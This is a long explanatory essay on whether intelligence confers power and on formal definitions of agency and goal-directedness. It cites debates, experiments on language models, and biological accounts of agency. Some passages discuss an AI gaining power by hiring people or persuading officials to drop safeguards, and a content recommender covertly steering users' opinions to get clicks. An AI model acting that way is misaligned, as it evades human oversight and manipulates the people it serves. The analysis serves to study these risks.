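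Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on limits outside the AI system. By playing against itself, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more places and collect better data. But that loop has taken more than two decades, because mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in drug testing and economic policy, where experiments involve people. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that a system can't remove such limits by improving its own design, and that society should keep many of them.

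In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so a faster machine wins, but he argues that most tasks aren't like chess. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, presumably because a clear letter can't get much clearer. In medical research the limit is knowledge, because nobody can calculate a drug's side effects from undiscovered facts.

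Other sceptics argue that physical materials and experiments limit progress. A physics laboratory can run only so many experiments a day, on instruments made of metals that people have to mine, ship, melt and cool. Even perfect data analysis doesn't make those metals arrive sooner. These sceptics also point out that the world has far more scientists than in 1950, but progress in fundamental physics hasn't sped up to match. This second argument is weaker, because adding people of similar ability is different from adding greater ability, and the remaining problems may be harder.

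Someone who looked only at people with power over others would overestimate how much intelligence matters in gaining that power. Intelligence may decide who gets a powerful position, but only among the few people in the running. For example, a king may choose the ablest of his ten children as his heir, but thousands of abler subjects never had a chance.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, turns this into an objection to the capability view. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concludes that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

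The objection works against any definition that counts results regardless of how a person got them. It fails against McCarthy's definition, which includes only the computational part of success. It also fails against the Legg-Hutter measure, which would score Stalin's policy across many environments. His party and secret police are features of only one of these, and most of the others have no secret police. Still, Patel's mistake is easy to make, since in ordinary life people judge intelligence mostly by results.

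### Tools, money and helpers

Defenders of intelligence reply that weapons and money are products of thought. A system that starts with only an internet connection could earn money by writing software, then pay people to do what it can't.

*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, uses a version of this argument against Patel. It concedes that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but points out that they hire clever people, such as physicists. It concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. On this view, people also need courage and goals, whereas an AI needs no courage, gets its goals from its users, and can hire both people and other AIs.

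The example of the physicists supports both sides. Rulers find intelligence very useful, but physicists who could build an atomic bomb still ended up working for Stalin. If the powerful can buy intelligence, cheap artificial intelligence may mostly strengthen those who already have money and armies. An AI that hires people needs a bank account or something to trade, and people willing to deal with it. Laws or banks can block its access to these, which is the kind of external limit Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

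An AI might get around such limits by persuasion. AI Futures Project expects laboratories with superintelligent systems to use them to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. *ai is not normal technology* argues that both predictions are already failing. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates. It also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but about 20% worse than the best human forecasters, and projected that the models would catch up with the best by mid-2027.

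The forecasting figures are some evidence against the prediction, but matching the best humans falls short of clearly beating them. The debate result is less relevant because changing someone's opinion on a debate topic is much easier than persuading an official to sign away a safeguard.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that better AI makes people more capable, because people use it as a tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people equipped with AI. *ai is not normal technology* objects that this counts every improvement in the machine as an improvement in the human. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat any computer alone. This held for a while, but by about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. Whether the same happens elsewhere depends on what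 the human contributes. In chess the human contributed only judgment, but a hospital worker may also have a licence, do physical work and be trusted by patients.

### Comparing people or comparing species

A common reply is that differences in intelligence between people reveal little about power, because people are so alike, and that the important comparison is between species. Humans have no claws, armour or venom, and for most of their history lions were a serious threat to them. Today the survival of lions depends on human decisions. Charm and political skill, which people often contrast with intelligence, also depend on the brain, and chimpanzees lack them at the human level.

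AI Futures Project adds that the difficulty of defining intelligence doesn't make the comparison meaningless. It borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which used the standard arguments against superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a snake can be longer than a person but much lighter, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

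The comparison shows that a large enough difference in thinking can lead to enormous power, but it is less clear that thinking alone was responsible. Early humans also had hands, could throw accurately and could outrun large prey over long distances because sweating kept them cool. The human brain has changed little in the last ten thousand years, while human power over nature has grown immensely. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence for their view that human ability comes from the mastery of tools and not from biology, pointing out that a time traveller from the savanna couldn't predict an election.

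Both sides can accept that no other species had the brain to accumulate such tools, and that the human brain achieved little without them for tens of thousands of years. They disagree about how long the next accumulation of tools would take. An AI wouldn't have to start from stone axes, because factories, laboratories and delivery services already exist, and it could think much faster than the people who built them. But some of the delay in human history came from waiting for harvests, voyages and failed experiments, and thinking faster doesn't speed up these physical processes.

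### The bottleneck formula

A formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computers made famous shows how much such waiting matters. Suppose a share x of a project consists of something other than thinking, and the rest of it becomes s times faster. The project then takes x + (1 − x)/s of the original time, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (x + (1 − x)/s)

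As s grows, the second part of the sum shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/x.

| Share that is not thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If 20% of the work is not thinking, no amount of intelligence can make the project more than 5 times faster. Online discussions sometimes give the limit as 1/(1 − x), which is correct only if x is the share of the work that can speed up. If x is the share that cannot, the formula gives 1.25 instead of 5 and wrongly implies that projects with more waiting can be sped up more.

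The formula is certain, but applying it assumes that x stays the same, and thinking can reduce the amount of other work a project needs. For example, a 100-day project might include ten two-day experiments, so that x is 20%. If better planning makes eight of the experiments unnecessary and the thinking is instant, the project takes 4 days and is 25 times faster. Those who expect rapid change usually argue this way, and say that people overestimate x because they have never seen really effective thinking.

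Intelligence can reduce the number of tests needed to find an answer, but only up to a point. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely compounds works, and a chemist can mix any number of them in one test to find out whether the mixture contains it. Testing the compounds one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, while splitting the remaining compounds in half each time takes at most 10. No strategy can guarantee success in fewer than 10 tests, because each yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit of information and the chemist needs log₂ 1,000, or nearly 10, bits. Getting below 10 takes additional knowledge about which compounds are likely to work.

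Such knowledge may already exist. AI Futures Project suggests that an AI that learned efficiently enough could extract a good deal of social science from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT has each day. It makes a similar point about driving. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. The difference must lie in how much a learner gets out of each hour.

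This is a strong reply about learning, although a teenager starts with more than fifteen years' experience of seeing and moving. It doesn't settle how long it takes to show that a driver is safe. Showing with 95% confidence, from driving records alone, that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. Making the car more intelligent doesn't reduce that number, unless regulators accept other evidence, such as a simulation. Teenagers don't have to provide such proof, so part of the delay reflects a decision about acceptable risk, which people could change.

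### Protein design as a test

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explained that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify a proof immediately, and AI has since settled problems that people had worked on for years. *ai is not normal technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

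In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins. A protein is a chain of chemical building blocks called amino acids. Their order helps determine the shape the chain folds into, which affects what the protein does. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and the place on each where a small new protein should attach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the model designed shapes for the new proteins using only reasoning and code. Specialised biology models then helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to make.

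OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 candidate proteins in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Results varied widely between targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), with 18 successes for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, but only one for TrkA. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher success rates, though such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and what they count as binding.

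The model did better on easier tasks. When it proposed new sequences for small proteins already known to bind, 75 of 88 designs bound one target, but only 8 of 59 bound another. When it redesigned the three loops that small antibodies use to bind their target, 128 of 182 designs still bound. For three new shapes, 14 of 107 designs bound.

Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*. Infobae mentions one piece of evidence against this. For a single new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

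Sceptics can point to the 287 designs that failed. Neither GPT-6.2 nor the specialised programs that filtered its designs could predict which ones would work, so Onava had to make and test about nine for every one that bound. The model also had no way to make a protein, so it could affect the physical world only through a company that had laboratory equipment and a reason to use it.

Nine tests per success is very few, however, compared with blind search. A chain of 60 amino acids can have 20⁶⁰ sequences, or about 10⁷⁸, and a random one will almost never bind a chosen target. The model's reasoning and the specialised programs replaced nearly all the experiments a blind search would have required. This is the main way intelligence gets around the bottleneck formula, and the experiment shows it working in the physical world. The general reasoner didn't do this alone, though, and a specialist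 program may well do the same job better.

Binding is also only an early step towards a drug. Researchers still have to find out whether the protein reaches the right part of the body, harms the patient or makes the patient better. Faster thinking can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. If thinking shortens the early steps, the later ones take up a larger share of the total time, so x rises as AI improves, unless better designs also mean that fewer trials fail. Fewer failures could be the larger benefit, since most of the cost of a failed drug comes late, but tests of binding can't show this.

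### Power in the six cases

The robot arm best shows the difference between the two measures. If its motors can bring the tool to 1,024 distinguishable positions, the arm gives whatever controls it 10 bits of empowerment. Its stored program uses none of those bits because it makes the same movements every time. The thermostat uses its empowerment well but has only about 1 bit, because its two signals leave the room either warm or cool an hour later.

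A model that can use a computer has far more power over the physical world than an equally intelligent model that can only write text. It could send a protein sequence to a company that makes proteins to order, pay for the protein and have it delivered to a laboratory. The text-only model could write the same sequence, but its power depends on how persuasive and useful its readers find it.

The theorem prover can influence only the replies of its proof checker. If the only possible replies were "valid" and "invalid", its empowerment would be at most 1 bit per attempt. A proof it finds may still matter a great deal to engineers or cryptographers, but that effect, too, begins when somebody reads it.

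If a paralysed person's brain sends commands that change nothing in the room, their empowerment is 0 bits on the usual definition. A device that read those commands and moved a cursor to one of four words on a screen would raise it to 2 bits per choice, without making the person any more intelligent.

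## Agency as goal-directed behaviour

A system such as the robot arm can have a lot of empowerment and still pursue no goal. Many researchers think that pursuing a goal makes a system an agent. Their definitions require neither life nor a body, so a program can meet them. It is hard to decide, though, when a system really has a goal.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, from whom Sutton took his test for goals, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. In the design stance, we assume it will work as its maker intended. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

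In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves unexplained why it follows a parabola and not some other path. The goal-based description is simpler for a strong Go program, such as the network that proposes moves in Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, because "it wants to win" is very short and a mechanical description would be an enormous list of connection strengths. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "heat when the room is cold" is about as simple as the goal-based description "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

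### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A device description gives a rule for choosing outputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer gives each description a starting weight and multiplies it by the probability that the description assigned to the recorded behaviour. If A is the total for all agent descriptions and D the total for all device descriptions, then

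P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The starting weights can follow Solomonoff's rule, which gives a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Suppose the shortest agent description of a thermostat takes 10 bits, the shortest device description takes 6, and both fit its behaviour equally well. Ignoring longer descriptions, the odds are 2^−6 / 2^−10, or 16 to 1, in favour of the device, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 1/17, or about 6%. Watching it for longer won't change this if both descriptions keep making the same predictions.

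In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and the kind of square ahead. Agent descriptions assumed that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. The odds in the table are calculated from the paper's reported probabilities.

| Movement | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
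| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Making 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a system following a simple reactive rule was unlikely to reach it by chance.

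On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. For this same path, the odds were over 100 trillion to 1 in favour of the triangle being an agent if the observer allowed agents to change their goals, but about a trillion to 1 in favour of it being a device if the observer assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout.

A further problem with the theoretical version is that a device description can contain a planning program with a goal written into it. If the planning program takes c bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. But this scheme doesn't penalise agent descriptions for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals. The result therefore depends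 partly on how the observer chooses to penalise computation.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) presents a test of whether one can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs about things it cannot observe, and its outputs as the best choices given those beliefs and some goal. The test does not compare predictions, so a machine could pass even if a mechanical description predicted its behaviour just as well as a description in terms of beliefs and goals.

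### How strongly a system pursues a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score measures how much better an observer can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The observer may assume any level of competence, so a system can pursue a goal badly and still get a positive score.

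In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer who expects random moves has an average surprise of 1 bit per move. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but errs one time in five averages about 0.72 bits. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in their natural-logarithm units. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit (0.69 in their units).

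A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues say that one could make such scores negative. They also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. In both cases, random behaviour is as good as the best behaviour. These examples are weak objections to measuring goal-directedness, since the stone scores zero, and so does the mouse if its choices make no difference to the outcome.

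Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to stop being hungry. Its movements fit all of these goals. An experimenter can separate some of them, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but finer distinctions will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculations become intractable when several agents react to one another, as two mice do when each must guess whether the other is bluffing.

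This seriously limits our ability to say exactly which goal a system has, but it is less of an obstacle to saying what kind of goal it has. A guard who sees someone try every door of a bank can suspect theft without knowing whether the person wants cash or jewels.

### A causal test for agents

We can predict what a system does by assuming it has a goal, even if that goal doesn't explain why the system does it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as a plug made for the purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against the definition of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does. It instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe.

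One example of the test puts a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter changes p or q, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and records which way it goes.

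| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |

If the mouse switches sides as the table predicts, the experimenter can find out what it is adapting for by breaking the links between choice, position and cheese. The experimenter can first stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it had been responding because of what its choice would bring about. Next, the experimenter can restore the effect of the choice but give the mouse cheese equally often in either square. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

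Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always find the best policy after a change and that no two agents share a goal. If a robot and a human have exactly the same goal, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent.

On its own, the thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains a game-playing program as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose policy no longer changes. Butlin does count the finished program as an agent, because he thinks having learned from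 consequences is enough.

Language models are harder to classify. A model's weights stay fixed after training, but if it reads that the "save" and "delete" commands have been swapped, it can switch to the other command. This is a change of policy if "policy" means what the model does in a given situation, but not if it means the whole rule that leads from past inputs to the next output, because that rule already covered this case.

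Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the causal definition and count such adjustments as a form of adaptation. They also require an agent to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and they grade systems on both abilities. They exclude thermostats and rate language models below self-driving cars on understanding outcomes, because they think the models have learned only correlations between prompts and responses. Language models have since succeeded at unfamiliar games, which makes that grade hard to defend.

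The causal test can also expose goals that designers did not intend. Earlier researchers proposed rewarding a content recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would probably train the user model on past behaviour. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender could therefore still be steering opinions to get clicks.

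### Can agency be measured without a frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measurement of agency is absolute. They adapt four conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. For each condition, they argue, the observer must make a choice that the system does not determine. Together, these choices form a frame of reference.

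The agent's boundary is the easiest part to accept as a matter of choice. It can make sense to count a stick as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. With a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the best policy. The paralysed person's score on the Legg-Hutter measure depended on the same kind of choice.

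An observer needs a list of possible causes to decide whether a movement comes from the thing itself, as when a bird flaps its wings, or from something else, as when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their test depends on this list. If an observer leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the mouse's position will look like its goal.

It is too easy to attribute goals to a system. One could say that a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20 °C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is worth zero. An observer therefore needs some principle for dismissing empty goals, such as preferring goals that improve predictions.

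Adaptation is ambiguous because it can mean a change in a system's output or a change in the rule that produces the output. The rule "on when cold, off when warm" gives different outputs for different inputs but never changes, so it adapts only in the first sense.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal proof, and the question of how to choose a frame, to later work. They also call the observer's choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than the examples support. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another, and they agree about which objects will collide. Similarly, two observers can describe the mouse with different variables and still agree about what it will do in every experiment.

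On almost any reasonable frame, a healthy adult is an agent and a rock is not. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that when researchers model agents from the outside, their interpretation may vary with the level of agency they assume. This variation matters most for borderline systems, and it lets people choose a convenient answer. For example, a developer could draw the boundary around the trained model alone and report that it never adapts, even if the model together with its memory and further training clearly does.

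### Degrees and parts of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single yes-or-no answer by grading agency on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system seeks certain states and maintains them when something disturbs them |
| Autonomy | Whether it starts activity by itself and relies on what it has learned |
| Efficacy | Whether it affects the world without someone else's help |
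| Planning | How far ahead it can pursue a goal through intermediate steps |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons that it can reflect on |

Minimal goal-directedness is necessary for any agency. Dung defines it much as Dennett would, but treats it as an objective pattern in behaviour, visible from the intentional stance. A chess program has it, because assuming that it wants to capture the queen can help predict its moves. A pocket calculator doesn't, because assuming that it wants correct answers adds nothing to knowing that it calculates. Dung thinks a chatbot without tools lacks autonomy and efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and only produces text.

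These grades do not always show which of two systems has more agency. Dung says that one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat and a language model may therefore have no overall ranking. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a shorter list of dimensions for policy use, including how persistently a system pursues its goals despite obstacles.

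Another approach splits agency into parts that different systems can supply. An agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and some means of carrying out the plan. A person has all four, but a navigation app can plan a route without having a goal of its own. The executor of a will plans and acts to achieve goals that somebody else wrote down. Future AI systems could combine a written goal, one model that interprets the situation, another that plans, and a set of tools.

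A planner is appealing for safety because it might have no goals of its own. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to commit a burglary, so it is possible to plan for a goal without adopting it. It is less clear that developers can train a powerful general planner without also giving it preferences that distort its plans. Even a planner without goals could become part of a harmful system, because someone can add a goal and a means of acting, as they can with a predictor that has no goals. The combination may then pass the causal test even though no part would pass alone.

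### Experiments with language models

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the ratio

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

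For example, suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, and a model could build an 18 cm one if it used its abilities fully. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A weak model can still score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. A separate test showed how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. Simulations then predicted how tall each model's tower would be if it measured just as carefully while building.

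Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the software replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia text to 20% of its replies.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most did not use their abilities fully; Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built poor towers.

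The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the ratio measures something fairly stable. Prompt wording also had some effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

A model with strong goals may still score low, because the experiment measures only how strongly it pursues the goal in its instructions. For example, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and that goal would compete with careful measurement. The models tested are also old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. The results are therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current systems.

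A system can also fail to reach its goal because it has a false belief. This is a problem for the intentional stance, because an observer who is free to ascribe any belief can explain away any mistake. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for independent evidence of beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in 300 grids, ten times each, and received the whole grid as text.

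The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 78.7% on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting.

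They then trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were correct for roughly 70% of squares. On average, they placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions, but they did not show walls clearly. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were best moves on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures may therefore have been sensible attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map.

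Some of these matches would happen by chance, because more than one of the four possible moves is often best. It is also uncertain whether the model used the information in these maps, because its moves did not change when Arghal and colleagues altered single layers of its activity at the points where they had read the maps.

### Do these definitions admit too much?

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) objects that a system can behave exactly like an agent without being one. A recording played in court may contain the same words as a witness's testimony, but only the witness can be held to the rule that testimony must be true. By this reasoning, a language model that refuses a harmful request only reproduces what a principled agent would say.

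The recording is a poor counterexample to the causal test, because the witness can answer a lawyer's unexpected question and the recording cannot. The same work says that the resemblance between models and agents breaks down in new situations, under pressure from attackers and when objectives conflict. If so, models and agents behave differently, and a wide enough set of tests would show it. The objection is stronger when applied to definitions that rely on a record of ordinary behaviour, or when read as a claim about responsibility, which requires more than pursuing a goal.

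A label that covers both thermostats and people may carry little information. Distinguishing degrees of agency helps, since a system that pursues one temperature with two possible outputs is no cause for concern. For predicting danger, Kenton and colleagues' definition may be too narrow, because a trained program with a fixed policy can do a lot of damage before its failure to adapt stops it.

### Goal-directedness in the six cases

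The robot arm is a device, as it was a mechanism under Sutton's test. The thermostat is more agent-like because it compensates for an open window, but it fails the causal test.

The text-only model and the computer-using model have the same policy, and both can adapt when the effects of their actions change. If the text-only model learns that its reader is a child, it can choose simpler words to get the same point across. If the computer-using model finds that a command now deletes files, it can look for another one. On Dung's dimensions, however, the computer-using model has more agency overall, because it has more efficacy and is equal on the others.

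The description "it is looking for a proof that the checker will accept" is far shorter than a list of the theorem prover's connection strengths. Someone could run the causal test by changing the checker to reject every proof by contradiction. The prover would pass if it used the checker's replies to switch methods, and fail if it worked through a fixed list of attempts.

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the paralysed person scores zero for every goal that concerns the room, because nothing they do affects it. On Dung's dimensions, they are still an agent, since they can plan and reflect as well as before, but they have no efficacy. The causal test finds no agent if the observer includes only variables about the room, but it can find one if the variables include the person's thoughts and feelings. For example, someone who counts in their head to stay calm would stop if counting began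 to make them anxious.

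## Agency as a property of living or embodied beings

Abel and colleagues hold that an observer has to choose where an agent ends and its environment begins. Researchers in a stricter tradition, rooted in biology, hold that a real agent draws this boundary itself by constantly rebuilding its own body. Much of this work belongs to enactivism, the view that minds arise from a living body's activity in its surroundings. Enactivists think a system is an agent only if the goals it pursues are its own.

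Philosophers have usually started from human intentional action, while the biological tradition starts from a single cell. Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes simpler kinds of agency hard to explain.

### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviews definitions from robotics, software and philosophy and finds that they share the idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. The paper turns this idea into three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

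*Individuality* means that the system separates itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. That person must already be an individual, so explaining all individuality by observers leads to an endless regress. A cell avoids this regress because its own chemistry produces the membrane around it. More formally, an individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated.

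*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of its exchanges with the environment. This is hard to pin down. The source can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence doesn't settle it either, since gravity dominates the path of a person who dives off a cliff just as much as the path of one who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry as the ability to change the terms of the exchange. Leaving out conditions that the system cannot affect, their equations are

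dS/dt = F(S, E, p)

dE/dt = G(S, E, p)

Δp = H(S), for a limited time

S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and p a condition that shapes how they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetric, but the equation for p is not, because the system's own state changes p. For example, a diver uses her leg muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and the fall then follows from physics alone. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so some dependence on the observer remains.

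*Normativity* means that the system regulates these exchanges by norms of its own. An animal can fail to find food, and the failure is bad for the animal itself, whereas a planet can't fail to follow its orbit. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremor, but the tremor isn't an action because it serves no norm. A kitten lying against its mother has its own need for warmth, but the warming isn't the kitten's action because the mother does it.

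### A bacterium and a thermostat

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It uses sugar to make and repair its own parts, including its membrane. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates the principle with an imaginary simple cell that runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule. Each round of the cycle turns one molecule of A into two, uses up one of F and releases one each of W and M. Without food, C cannot turn back into A, so the cycle stops and nothing replaces the membrane molecules that decay. If the cell makes M too slowly, it bursts or falls apart. "Too slowly" here means too slowly for the network to survive, which does not depend on an observer's opinion.

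The asymmetry comes from swimming. The bacterium detects whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling and adjusts the rotation of its flagella, the threads that propel it, so that on average it moves towards more sugar. It senses only this change over time and has no map of its surroundings. But by swimming it changes how much sugar reaches it, and the sugar keeps it alive. A tornado also sustains its own pattern for a while, but it can do nothing to prolong itself when the temperature and pressure change.

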